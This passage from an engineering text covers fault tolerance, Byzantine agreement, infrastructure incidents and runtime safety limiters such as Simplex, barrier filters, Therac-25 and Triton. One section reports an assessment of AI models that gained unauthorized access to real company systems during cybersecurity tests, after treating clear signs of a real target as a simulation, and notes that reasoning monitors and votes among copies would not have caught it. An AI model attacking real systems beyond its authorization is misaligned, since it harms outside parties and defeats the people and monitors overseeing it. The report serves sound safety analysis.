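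Waymo replied that the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights mainly caused the gridlock. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. It was now giving the cars information about regional power failures so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", and it promised to improve its emergency procedures and training for first responders.

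The change should shorten the queue, but it also removes a check, so its safety depends on how well a car can judge a dark junction alone. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars usually can, although Waymo doesn't say how many involved a request. It also doesn't explain what a car does while waiting for an answer, which is Smith's main criticism. Fewer requests make a long wait less likely. A car that pulled over after a fixed time without an answer would also cope with a dead link, at least where there was space.

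Stalled Waymo cars also contributed to gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026. San Francisco's mayor then asked California for new standards on automated vehicles in emergencies and at major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Later that month, Pho (2026) reported in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* on proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

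### The nationwide grounding of November 2026

Too many messages can be as harmful as too few. On 13 November 2026, about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds flooded the network that the FAA, the US aviation regulator, uses for air traffic control. The flood disrupted radar feeds and communications with aircraft at 17 of the 22 centres that control flights en route, according to Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop*. The FAA halted departures nationwide from about 3:30 pm until 8:15 pm Eastern time.

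Investigators traced the excess traffic to a radar site in Texas and a radio site in Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router. The network recovered when L3Harris blocked both sites. The FAA found no indication of an attack. It then turned off the broadcast function on the routers where the flood began and, as a precaution, on about 60 similar ones.

L3Harris blamed the fault on an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a change from copper wire to optical fibre, while the router's manufacturer said that the device "functioned as it was configured by the installer" (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). The head of the FAA told Congress on 1 December that the cause was a new router on a flawed fibre line (Scripps News, 2026, *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air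 traffic*). He also said that the contractor had accidentally set off the grounding while trying to solve a network problem (Chappell, 2026, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*).

Whichever explanation is right, checksums and sequence numbers would not have stopped the flood, because a message can pass those checks and still use network capacity that other messages need. The usual defence is to limit how much traffic any one site can send, so that a faulty router disrupts only its own site rather than most of the country. Faster detection would also have helped. The transportation secretary criticised L3Harris for taking too long to find and contain the problem.

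The FAA could stop departures safely because an aircraft at the gate is already safe and stays there unless it receives a clearance to leave. About 3,500 aircraft were already in the air and could not simply stop. They all landed safely because some radio frequencies and radar feeds still worked, so controllers could still track aircraft and talk to pilots. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though the FAA notes that the grounding did not directly cause every cancellation.

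## Compromised and misbehaving nodes

A crashed node stops sending messages, so the other nodes can detect the crash with a timeout, as they would a dead link. A node with a Byzantine fault keeps sending messages, but they may be false or differ between recipients.

The ways nodes can fail determine how much equipment a system needs. If nodes can only crash, two computers are enough to survive one failure, because whatever the survivor sends is correct. Designers often assume that computers fail only by crashing. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease argue that designers cannot make this assumption when a system must be extremely reliable.

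### Why three computers can't agree

Suppose three computers handle the end of each delivery to the example tank. The gauge computer orders either "divert" or "continue". On "divert", the valve computer shuts the tank's inlet and the diversion computer opens the way to another tank. If only the inlet shuts, pressure builds up in the blocked pipeline. If only the diversion opens, fuel keeps entering a tank that is nearly full. The design therefore has to meet two conditions:

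1. All healthy computers act on the same order.
2. If the gauge computer is healthy, they act on the order it sent.

Every message arrives, unlike in the two-generals problem, but one of the three computers may be faulty. The messages are unsigned, so a faulty computer can misreport what another one sent.

Now suppose the valve computer receives "divert" from the gauge computer, but the diversion computer reports that its own order was "continue". If the diversion computer is faulty and its report is false, the second condition requires the valve computer to divert. But the gauge computer may instead be faulty and have sent two different orders. The valve computer receives the same messages in both cases, so it has to divert in both.

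If the gauge computer is the faulty one, however, the diversion computer faces the same problem in reverse, because it has received "continue" from the gauge computer and a report of "divert" from the valve computer, which could be faulty as far as it can tell. By the same reasoning, it has to continue. The inlet shuts while the diversion stays closed, so the two healthy computers have broken the first condition. Further messages don't help if those from the faulty computer stay consistent. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments of this kind have also "proved" false results, and refer readers to a rigorous proof they published in 1980.

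For larger groups, tolerating f faulty nodes takes at least 3f + 1 nodes in total. Suppose a method let six nodes tolerate two faulty ones. Three computers could then each run the programs of two of those nodes. One faulty computer would amount to two faulty nodes, which the method tolerates, so three computers would reach agreement despite a faulty one. That is impossible, so the method for six nodes can't exist. The same minimum applies even if the nodes only have to choose times within ten minutes of each other.

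Adding a fourth computer, which might control the pipeline's pump, is enough to tolerate one faulty node. The gauge computer sends its order to the other three, and each of them passes on what it received to the other two. Each then acts on the majority of the three values it has received.

- If the diversion computer is faulty, the valve and pump computers each hold two copies of the true order and at most one false one.
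- If the gauge computer is faulty and sends "divert" to two computers and "continue" to one, all three hold the same three values and reach the same majority.

The requirement is higher than the 2q + 1 sensors that can outvote q false readings, because that calculation assumes one trusted computer receives every reading. Here the computers must first make sure they are all using the same readings.

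The number of messages rises quickly with the number of faults to be tolerated. The last round contains 6 messages for one faulty node among four, 120 for two among seven and 3,024 for three among ten, although nodes can combine some of them. A failed link between two nodes also counts toward the number of faults the system can tolerate, because the other nodes can't distinguish it from a faulty node.

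Controllers can often enforce a hard limit without having to agree with each other. Suppose two controllers have their own gauges, and either can cut the power that holds the tank's valve open. An intruder who takes over one of them can stop deliveries for no reason, but can't keep the valve open once the other has cut the power. In general, f + 1 such controllers can enforce the limit even if f of them are faulty. This works only where one action is always safe, which is true of the tank's valve but not of an aircraft's elevators.

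### What signatures prove

A digital signature is a code, attached to a message, that only the sender can produce but anyone can check. With signatures, three computers are enough. If the gauge computer signs "divert" for one computer and "continue" for the other, those two can exchange the signed orders. This proves to both that the gauge computer is faulty, because no other computer could have signed both orders. Both then follow a rule fixed in advance, such as "divert". The method works for any number of faulty nodes, as long as the healthy ones can reach each other without relying on faulty ones.

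A signature proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it, but it doesn't prove that the message is true. If the gauge jams at 9.0 m, its computer will sign 9.0 m every second. An intruder who controls that computer can usually make it sign any level. The signature on an old message also remains valid, so every message needs a sequence number so the receiver can reject replays.

Agreement has the same weakness. Lamport and colleagues point out that their methods guarantee only that all healthy computers use the same input, even if that input is meaningless. An important measurement still needs several independent sensors.

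### Byzantine faults in spacecraft and aircraft

These faults also occur without an intruder. On 13 May 2008, during the fuelling of a space shuttle, one of its four control computers disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later another disagreed with the rest, and during troubleshooting the remaining two disagreed with each other as well. All four computers were working correctly, according to NASA's *System Agreement Failures*. The fault was a cracked diode in a unit that sent data to all of them.

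The crack weakened some of the electrical pulses in each message to a level between a clear 0 and a clear 1. The least sensitive receiver missed these pulses first, and the others missed them as the crack widened. Four computers are enough to tolerate one Byzantine fault, but the shuttle's designers had not written the data-comparison software to handle one correctly. More than 20 years earlier, a technician in a laboratory had fitted the wrong resistors to a shuttle data line, splitting the four computers into two disagreeing pairs.

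RISKS Digest (2005), a long-running forum on computer failures, quotes a 2003 paper by Driscoll and colleagues about a type of aircraft that in theory had enough redundancy to tolerate at least two Byzantine faults. Its designers had not built it to handle such faults, and each one disabled two or three supposedly independent units at once. Engineers had calculated the probability of two such failures in the reporting period as 5 × 10⁻¹³, and of three as 6 × 10⁻²³. After several incidents, the fleet was days from being grounded when engineers found a fix. Details of the incidents are not public.

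Timing can divide a network in the same way. In radiation tests of a data network for vehicles, damaged chips sometimes sent messages slightly too early. Chips with fast clocks accepted these messages while chips with slow clocks rejected them, and the two groups stopped communicating with each other. The network's rules required chips in the smaller group to shut themselves down. But the damaged chip could end up in the larger group and divide it again. NASA reports that in several tests the whole system eventually failed.

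Healthy computers can also disagree because they read a changing value at different moments. Suppose two of the tank's computers each take the median of three gauges and reject any gauge more than 0.10 m from it. The lowest gauge shows 9.56 m, the highest shows 9.75 m, and the middle one fluctuates. One computer reads the middle gauge at 9.64 m and rejects the highest. The other reads it at 9.67 m and rejects the lowest, so the two computers rely on different gauges from then on.

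Driscoll, in *Murphy Was an Optimist*, a talk on rare failures in aviation and space electronics, concludes that letting nodes vote each other out is dangerous, because one Byzantine fault can make healthy nodes expel each other. He considers it safer for a node to shut itself down. In a self-checking pair, for example, two processors do the same work and stop sending output if their results differ. Shutting down can also be dangerous if every node does it. When an Airbus A330 landed at Taipei on 14 June 2020, all three of its primary flight control computers shut down, and the aircraft stopped ten metres from the end of the runway. Daniels (2022), in *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?*, attributes the shutdowns to the same agreement problem.

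### Discarding extreme values

Relaying every message through every node takes too much communication in a large network. Resilient consensus needs less, and suits values that only need to converge. In each round, a node compares its neighbours' values with its own, discards the most extreme and averages the rest with its own. According to *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017), to tolerate F faulty neighbours, a node discards the F highest of the values above its own and the F lowest of the values below its own. If there are fewer than F values on either side, it discards all the values on that side.

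Suppose five battery controllers on a small 50 Hz grid share frequency readings so that they respond alike. All five are linked, and F is 1. Controllers A to D have slightly different readings, while E is faulty and sends 52.00 Hz to A and B but 47.00 Hz to C and D.

| Controller | Own value | Value from E | Values it averages | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49.90 | 52.00 | 49.90, 49.92, 49.94, 49.96 | 49.93 |
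| B | 49.92 | 52.00 | 49.92, 49.94, 49.96 | 49.94 |
| C | 49.94 | 47.00 | 49.90, 49.92, 49.94 | 49.92 |
| D | 49.96 | 47.00 | 49.90, 49.92, 49.94, 49.96 | 49.93 |

After one round, the gap between the healthy controllers has shrunk from 0.06 to 0.02 Hz. A plain average of all five values would have given A and B 50.34 Hz, and they would have reduced their output when the grid needed more.

E can also send believable values, but it can't move the result outside the range of the healthy controllers' values. B keeps a value above its own only if it has discarded another that is at least as high. If the value it kept came from E, the one it discarded came from a healthy controller. The same applies to low values. E can therefore pull the result towards 49.90 or 49.96 Hz, but not past either.

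The method depends on how the nodes are linked. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) defines a network as r-robust if, for any two separate groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with r or more neighbours outside its group. The healthy nodes will converge if the network is (2F + 1)-robust and no healthy node has more than F faulty neighbours. Five fully linked controllers qualify for F = 1, which requires 3-robustness. Of any two separate groups, the smaller has at most two members, so each member has at least three neighbours outside the group.

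A network can have many links and still fail to reach agreement. Suppose a grid has two regions of ten controllers each. Every controller is linked to the other nine in its region and to one partner in the other region. An attacker would have to remove ten controllers to cut this network in two. But if one region starts at 49.9 Hz and the other at 50.1 Hz, every controller discards its partner's value as extreme, and the regions never converge, even with no faulty node. Zhang and colleagues also prove that checking the robustness of an arbitrary network is coNP-complete, which means that no fast method is known for large networks. Designers can't rely on a network that falls slightly short of the robustness requirement either, because some networks that are only 2F-robust fail to converge, according to *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control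 Systems* (2022).

### When several nodes fail together

All these results assume a maximum number of faulty nodes. Attacks and software errors can exceed that maximum by affecting many nodes at once. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Castro and Liskov (1999) expected their kind of algorithm to become more important because both were increasingly common.

Suppose that an intruder has a 1% chance of obtaining any one password. The table gives the probability that the intruder controls more nodes than the system can tolerate.

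| Nodes | Faulty nodes tolerated | Separate passwords | One shared password |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.0006 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.00003 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.000002 | 0.01 |

Adding nodes helps a great deal if each has its own password, but not at all if they share one. A flaw in a product that every site has bought, or a defective update that reaches every node on the same night, has the same effect as a shared password.

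Different teams can write the software for different nodes, so that no single bug affects a third or more of them. With four nodes, this means four separate versions. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a commentary on Castro and Liskov's paper of the same name, notes that this is difficult and not always effective, because programmers tend to make similar mistakes in similarly tricky places. Updating one node at a time and giving each its own password take less effort, but neither removes a flaw that all the nodes already share.

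### The Polish attacks of December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during frost and snowstorms, attackers damaged equipment at about 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, the attackers disabled the controllers that linked each site's substation to the regional grid operator. The operators could no longer communicate with the sites or control them remotely, but the farms continued to generate electricity.

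The sites shared several weaknesses. Most used the same make of controller, many devices still had their factory passwords, and reusing passwords across sites is common in the industry. The damage within each substation appears to have been at least partly automated. The attackers failed to get into some control-screen computers that had different passwords, and those were left undamaged. Because of the shared weaknesses, the 30 sites were closer to one faulty node than to 30 independent ones.

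The farms kept generating, so, like the Enercon turbines in 2022, they didn't need a remote link to run. The attack didn't test whether they could withstand false commands, because the attackers destroyed the controllers instead of using them to change the farms' output. CERT Polska states that the attackers' level of access created a risk of disrupting generation, but its analysis found that losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid at that time. Attackers with the same access to several hundred sites might have been able to destabilise it.

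In two cases the attackers also shut down protection relays, which detect electrical faults and isolate the affected equipment. The relays could not restart. The report mentions no electrical fault at either site while its relay was down, so it gives no evidence of whether other equipment would have cleared one. If a fault had occurred and nothing else had cleared it, the result would have been a missed trip.

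The attackers also reached two plants that supply heat and electricity. At the larger one, which heats the homes of nearly half a million customers, security software blocked an attempt to erase its data. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* covers the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. There the attackers stopped several controllers and locked the staff out of them. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. Operators reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, and customers did not lose heat or electricity.

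Contractors were doing maintenance at the plant, so its managers first assumed that an engineer had made a mistake. They began repairs at about 7:30 am, but the attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10. The emergency team suspected an attack only because it knew of the other incidents that day, and it needed more than three months to trace the attackers' route.

The attackers had come from a wind farm, through a private mobile data network that the regional grid operator used to communicate with both sites. The network was separate from the internet, but any device on it could contact any other, so an intruder at one customer's site could reach the rest. CERT Polska found this arrangement common in Poland and believes it is widespread elsewhere. It advises plants to trust such a network no more than the internet if they can't check its security themselves, and to block connections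 between devices that don't need them.

### AI models that misjudged their surroundings

A node can also cause harm when nobody has hijacked it and it would pass every identity check. In September 2026 Anthropic, an AI company, published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

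Anthropic found that models tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that their surroundings were real, and that they pursued the assigned task even when this could cause harm. When researchers later replayed parts of the most serious incident with stronger signs that the target was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model recognised that its target was a real company and assumed it was allowed to attack. A third eventually realised that its surroundings were real and stopped. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts at concealment.

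A second program that reads a model's stated reasoning may not catch this kind of error. One set of monitors would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the target as simulated. Adding more copies of the model may not help either, because they don't count as independent nodes under the 3f + 1 rule. In one of the incidents, four separate runs of the same model attacked the same company, so a vote among those four would have approved the attack.

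The testers had asked these models to carry out attacks and had switched off the usual safeguards. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The company also believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as planned. Isolation would have prevented them regardless of what the models concluded about their surroundings.

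### Limiting authority

Designers can apply the same principle to physical equipment by limiting each node's authority. The harm from a faulty node then has a maximum, whatever messages it sends. Three kinds of cap are useful:

- A range cap limits how far remote commands can move a quantity.
- A rate cap limits how quickly they can move it.
- A total-power cap limits how much equipment one account, supplier or update system can control.

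The fleet described earlier has 10,000 solar units of 100 kW each, on a grid with 600 MW of reserve. An intruder who could switch off the whole fleet would remove up to 1 GW. If each unit's hardware instead ignored any remote command that would move its output more than 20 kW above or below a value set on site, the largest possible swing, from the top of that range to the bottom, would be 40 kW per unit, or 400 MW for the fleet. A rate cap of 1 kW per second per unit would spread this swing over 40 seconds, giving other generators time to respond.

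These figures hold even if the intruder controls all 10,000 units, so nobody has to estimate f. But if the fleet grows to 15,000 units, the largest swing reaches 600 MW and uses up the whole reserve. No unit can enforce the total-power cap because none measures the size of the fleet. The grid operator has to enforce it when connecting new equipment, by requiring any further units to have separate passwords, control systems and updates.

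Caps also restrict the legitimate operator. If the grid has 700 MW too much solar power, remote commands can remove only 200 MW when every unit starts at its set value. The units can make larger reductions themselves when they measure high frequency or voltage, since that response doesn't depend on messages. Any other large change requires a site visit or a separate, better-protected channel, which then becomes a target.

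At the tank, remote commands might set any target level up to 9.7 m, while a narrow section of pipe limits the rise to 1 mm per second. The float switch wired to the valve's power supply still trips at 9.885 m. A compromised controller could not overfill the tank, though it could leave the tank empty or send fuel to the wrong place.

If the 20 kW limit is a setting in the same software that receives remote commands and updates, an intruder can raise the limit and then exceed the original 20 kW. The cap has to be in a part that no remote connection can alter, such as a fuse, a pipe restriction or a chip that accepts changes only from someone on site. The disabled relays in Poland show that attackers can reach protective devices too, so a separate limiter could also be exposed.

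## A separate limiter that can overrule the controller

A limiter is a separate device or program that can overrule the controller to enforce a hard limit. Unlike a fixed cap, such as a narrow section of pipe, which restricts the controller all the time, a limiter intervenes only when the plant approaches the limit. The limit holds even if the controller is complicated, badly tested or compromised, provided that the limiter works and the controller can't bypass or disable it.

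### Five kinds of limiter

| Limiter | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Relief valve | A spring holds a disc over an opening until high pressure lifts it | The released fluid needs somewhere to go |
| Hardwired interlock | Wires and relays cut the power when a switch detects danger | Changing the limit means altering the hardware |
| Safety instrumented system | A separate computer, with its own sensors, trips the plant | Anyone who can reprogram the computer can disable it |
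| Simplex arrangement | A switch passes control to a simple, verified controller | The switch must act early enough for that controller to succeed |
| Safety filter | A program changes each unsafe command to the nearest safe one | It needs an accurate model and accurate measurements |

Relief valves and hardwired interlocks, such as a float switch wired to a tank's valve, have no software. A relief valve also needs no electricity, although it can stick, as one did at Three Mile Island.

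Safety instrumented systems are common in refineries and chemical plants. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report by the industrial security company Dragos, explains that they usually act on the equipment so that the normal controller cannot keep running it. They can combine many measurements and apply different limits during start-up and normal running, which would otherwise take a great many relays.

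In a Simplex arrangement, an unverified high-performance controller runs the plant most of the time, and a simpler, verified one takes over when the plant nears a safety limit. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, credits the idea to a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha and lists later uses in flight control and spacecraft. Engineers call this general approach runtime assurance because it relies on checks during operation rather than on proving the main controller correct beforehand.

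### When to switch

The Simplex switch has to act while the plant is still in its recoverable set, the conditions from which the fallback can keep the limit. At each check it applies this rule:

leave the controller in charge only if every condition the plant could reach before the next check is recoverable

With the example tank's valve open, the recoverable set ends at a true level of 9.935 m. If the gauge shows y, the true level may be y + 0.050, and it rises 0.001 m per second until the next check, T seconds later. The controller may therefore continue only if:

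y + 0.050 + 0.001·T ≤ 9.935

The fallback takes over above a reading of 9.884 m when checks run every second, but it has to take over above 9.825 m when they run every minute.

A better fallback lets the controller operate at higher tank levels. If a new valve cut the response time from 65 seconds to 30, the recoverable set would extend to 9.970 m and the switch to the fallback could happen as late as 9.919 m. A fallback that only halved the flow would have no recoverable set, because the tank would still eventually overflow.

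The edge of the recoverable set is a single number for the tank, but for an aircraft or a chemical reactor it depends on many quantities. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes two ways to find it. Engineers can derive a simple formula in advance, which is quick to check but often excludes some recoverable states. Or a program can test the controller's planned commands during operation and use a stored safe sequence if the test doesn't finish in time.

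### The control barrier condition

A safety filter can reduce the flow gradually instead of switching it off. Many filters use a control barrier condition, which lets the plant approach its limit only at a speed that shrinks with the distance left. If h is that distance, the condition is:

rate of change of h ≥ −α·h

The constant α sets how quickly the remaining distance may shrink. Tan and colleagues' method for falsified sensors used the same condition in separate time steps. For the tank, h is 10 m minus the level. If α is 0.001 per second, the condition becomes:

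permitted rise = 0.001 × (10 − level)

At 9.0 m the filter lets the level rise by 1 mm per second, which is the rate at full flow, so it doesn't restrict the flow below that level. At 9.5 m it permits 0.5 mm per second, and at 9.9 m only 0.1 mm per second. If the tank's valve can open partway and the level reading is exact, the fuel keeps getting closer to the rim but never reaches it.

With this filter, filling the tank from 9.0 m to the trip setting of 9.885 m takes about 2,160 seconds, compared with 885 seconds at full flow. Raising α from 0.001 to 0.01 would remove this delay, because the filter would then reduce the flow only above 9.9 m. But if each adjustment took 65 seconds to have an effect, the tank would overflow about 110 seconds after passing 9.9 m, even with a perfect gauge. With an α of 0.001, the same valve is fast enough to prevent an overflow.

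Now suppose the gauge reads 0.8 m low. When the fuel reaches the rim at 10.0 m, the gauge shows 9.2 m, and the filter permits:

0.001 × (10 − 9.2) = 0.0008 m per second

The fuel spills at 0.8 mm per second, four-fifths of the full flow, and the filter would not stop the flow completely until the true level reached 10.8 m. The formula is correct, and the filter applies it correctly throughout. An ordinary trip that relied on the same gauge would also fail, because it would start only when the true level reached 10.685 m.

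The usual repair is to subtract the largest possible error from the remaining distance. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) does this for estimates whose error changes over time, and proves that the true plant stays safe as long as the error stays within its stated bound. For the tank, with a bound of 0.05 m:

permitted rise = 0.001 × (10 − reading − 0.05)

The filter now permits no rise at the rim if the gauge reads 0.05 m low, but it still permits 0.75 mm per second if the gauge reads 0.8 m low. A bound of 0.8 m would cover that fault, but it would leave the top 0.8 m of the tank empty whenever the gauge was accurate.

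### A filter for cameras under attack

Finding an error bound is harder when a neural network estimates the plant's state from camera images, because a tiny change to the pixels can produce a large error in the estimate. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, calculate a new bound for each image in three steps:

1. They assume that an attacker may have changed each pixel by up to a stated amount.
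2. A verification program calculates limits on what the network could output for any image within that amount. Adding the network's normal error gives a range that contains the true state.
3. If the controller's command is safe for every state in the range, even under the worst disturbance, the filter lets it through. Otherwise the filter chooses the command with the best worst-case result.

A plant that starts in its recoverable set provably stays there under two main assumptions. First, near the edge of the set, one direction of control must be safe for every state the plant might be in. Second, the range of possible states must be small enough for such a direction to exist, which the software has to check during operation. For example, an aircraft that might be near the left edge of a runway should steer right, but if it might be near either edge, no direction is safe in both cases.

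The main test simulated an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s on a runway 20 m wide. Altered images made the unprotected aircraft leave the runway, but the filter kept it on. All 100,000 simulated paths that started from positions consistent with the first image also stayed on the runway when the filter was used. For about three metres, the range of possible positions extended past the runway's edge. The filter responded with the sharpest available right turn, which moved every possible position in a safe direction. Each calculation took about 0.03 seconds, less than the 0.1 seconds between commands.

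Rober and colleagues also compared their filter with three barrier filters designed for uncertain measurements. With moderate measurement errors, two of these were more cautious than necessary and the third crossed the limit. When the errors doubled, one of the cautious filters could no longer find a command that met its condition.

These results come from simulations with few variables. The filter requires an advance calculation that grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the proof covers only one control input at a time. The hardest assumption to justify is the maximum change per pixel. Someone who can replace the whole camera image can exceed that maximum, so the filter still needs a protected camera link or a second kind of sensor.

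### Guarantees that hold for any controller

A plant owner may want to replace or retrain the controller without repeating the whole safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines what a limiter needs for its guarantee to still hold after such a change. The paper proves theorems but reports no experiments.

They start with a common mistake. Suppose the limiter tests each command that the controller proposes, and wrongly accepts an unsafe one 5% of the time. After a rejection, the controller proposes something else. If all its proposals are unsafe and the errors are independent, the chance that the limiter accepts one is:

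1 − 0.95ᵏ

Here k is the number of attempts. The chance is 40% after 10 attempts and 92% after 50. Many planning programs try alternatives until one passes, so the controller doesn't have to be malicious.

The remedy is for the limiter to work out the whole set of permitted commands from the measurements, before it considers any proposal. If that set contains no unsafe command, further attempts gain nothing. The chance of breaking the limit is then at most:

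Γ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … ) + η

Γ is the probability that the true state ever falls outside the limiter's estimated range. Each ε is the probability that the limiter miscalculates the permitted set in one check, and η is the probability that the fallback design fails. Suppose Γ and η are both 0.001 for a 5,000-second delivery to the tank, with one check per second. If each check has a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake, the checks add 0.005, more than the other two terms together. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend making every ε zero by using a calculation with no random element, such as comparing a reading with 9.885 m.

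The bound holds for any controller, even one that an intruder installs during the delivery, as long as the controller can reach the actuator only through the limiter. A limiter that skips its check when the controller reports high confidence violates this condition, because a faulty controller can report high confidence every time. The bound also assumes one limiter on one path to the equipment, so several limiters on separate paths would need a new analysis.

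A second theorem covers limiters that can't fully observe the plant, the problem that Al-Eryani's monitor faced. Suppose filling is safe in one situation and unsafe in another. Then:

a + b + d ≥ 1

Here a is the chance that the limiter permits filling in the unsafe situation, b is the chance that it refuses filling in the safe one, and d measures how well the readings distinguish the two, from 0 for identical readings to 1 for readings that never overlap. If the gauge gives the same readings at 9.5 m and 9.95 m, d is 0. A limiter that permits filling at 9.95 m no more than 1% of the time must then refuse it at 9.5 m at least 99% of the time, however it is programmed. Designers can add a sensor, rule out the dangerous case with a physical restriction, or accept the unnecessary stops.

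A limiter also enforces only the limits that engineers have written into it. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave simulated cars faulty route commands, such as skipping a checkpoint or entering a restricted area. A Simplex limiter that checked for collisions and similar dangers detected none of these faults, and 44% of the 108 trips succeeded, the same share as with no limiter. A monitor that also checked the route raised the success rate to 73%. A rule against entering restricted areas may well belong in the limiter, but a checkpoint rule doesn't necessarily, because missing a checkpoint is usually a failed goal and not a broken hard limit, and every added function makes the limiter harder to verify.

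### What has to be separate

A limiter drawn as a separate box on a diagram is not necessarily independent of the controller. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) makes this point about Simplex designs and recommends analysing shared sensors, power, processors, communication, timing and memory. The table adapts that list to the tank and adds the valve and two human factors.

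| Shared item | How one event can defeat both controller and limiter | Separation at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A stuck gauge misleads both | The limiter has its own float switch |
| Logic | The same software error occurs in both | The limiter uses relays or a different program |
| Power | A voltage surge damages both | Each has its own supply |
| Network | An intruder or a flood of traffic reaches both | The limiter has direct wiring |
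| Valve | It jams open | The limiter closes a second valve |
| Maintenance | One technician miscalibrates both | Different people work on them on different days |
| Authority to change settings | One account can raise the target and the trip setting | Someone else holds a physical key to the limiter |

Not every shared item is equally harmful. If the trip works by removing power, a power cut that affects both devices simply closes the valve. A shared gauge is much worse. Suppose the controller would overfill the tank once every ten years, and the limiter fails one time in a hundred. If they are independent, the tank overflows about once in 1,000 years. If a gauge they share causes a tenth of the controller's failures, the rate per year is:

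0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0109

That is about once every 92 years. Making the limiter's own parts ten times more reliable would lengthen the interval only to 99 years, whereas a separate gauge would restore the original 1,000.

A second copy of the same computer doesn't provide independent logic, because both copies contain the same software faults. According to *GURU*, these shared faults are the main concern about common-cause failure in nuclear plants' digital control systems.

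The limiter and the controller can share some information without harm. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on self-driving systems, mentions an earlier design in which the safe controller sends limited information to the complex one to reduce unnecessary takeovers. At the tank, the limiter could send its own reading to the controller, which could then slow the flow before the limiter trips. Sending information from the controller to the limiter is riskier, because a fault in the controller might then affect the limiter's decision.

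### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. It could treat patients with an electron beam or with X-rays. Producing X-rays required an electron beam about 100 times as strong, with a metal filter on a turntable in its path. If the strong beam came on without the filter, the patient received far too much radiation.

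The older Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits to prevent this. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), decided not to duplicate all of them in the Therac-25. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, software checks replaced many of the hardware interlocks, and the computer that positioned the turntable also checked its position. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, with no justification.

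At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator mistakenly typed the code for X-rays and quickly corrected it to electrons. The screen showed the settings as verified. The machine then delivered an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads to a small area of the patient's back, instead of 180 rads over a larger one. It paused with an unexplained error code and displayed a dose far below the prescribed one, so the operator pressed the key to continue and it fired again. An AECL engineer who came to inspect it reportedly told the clinic that the machine could not overdose a patient. The patient died of complications five months after the accident.

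The dose display failed in the same accident as the beam control. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, explain that the strong beam overloaded the radiation detectors, so they gave a low reading. A limiter that used those detectors would have needed to detect the overload.

After the accidents, investigators found related software faults in the older Therac-20, but these had injured nobody because its hardware interlocks blocked the beam. The two machines' programs were not identical, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, but it is unusually direct evidence in favor of an independent limiter.

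AECL first proposed correcting the software, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that software alone could not ensure safe operation and required a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL also added a circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after one pulse. An FDA official later wrote that nobody could be certain they had found every software error, but that the new hardware and software protections would prevent catastrophic results.

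Leveson and Turner advise engineers to keep standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control, and to make sure that no single software error can cause a catastrophe. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson found in *The Therac-25* that software still often replaced hardware backups and often controlled the ones that remained.

### Triton

In 2017 intruders reached the safety instrumented system at Petro Rabigh, a large refinery and chemical plant in Saudi Arabia, with malware later named Triton. FBI guidance from 2022 describes the malware as designed to make safety systems stop working or work unsafely. It was therefore meant to keep the system from tripping when it should, but it instead caused two spurious trips.

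On 2 June one safety controller tripped and halted the refinery. Engineers from the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, attributed this to a mechanical failure, and the plant restarted after seven days. On the evening of 4 August six controllers tripped. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022), the second shutdown lasted ten days and cost about $938,000 in revenue. E&E News reported that the control-room staff had noticed nothing wrong with the process.

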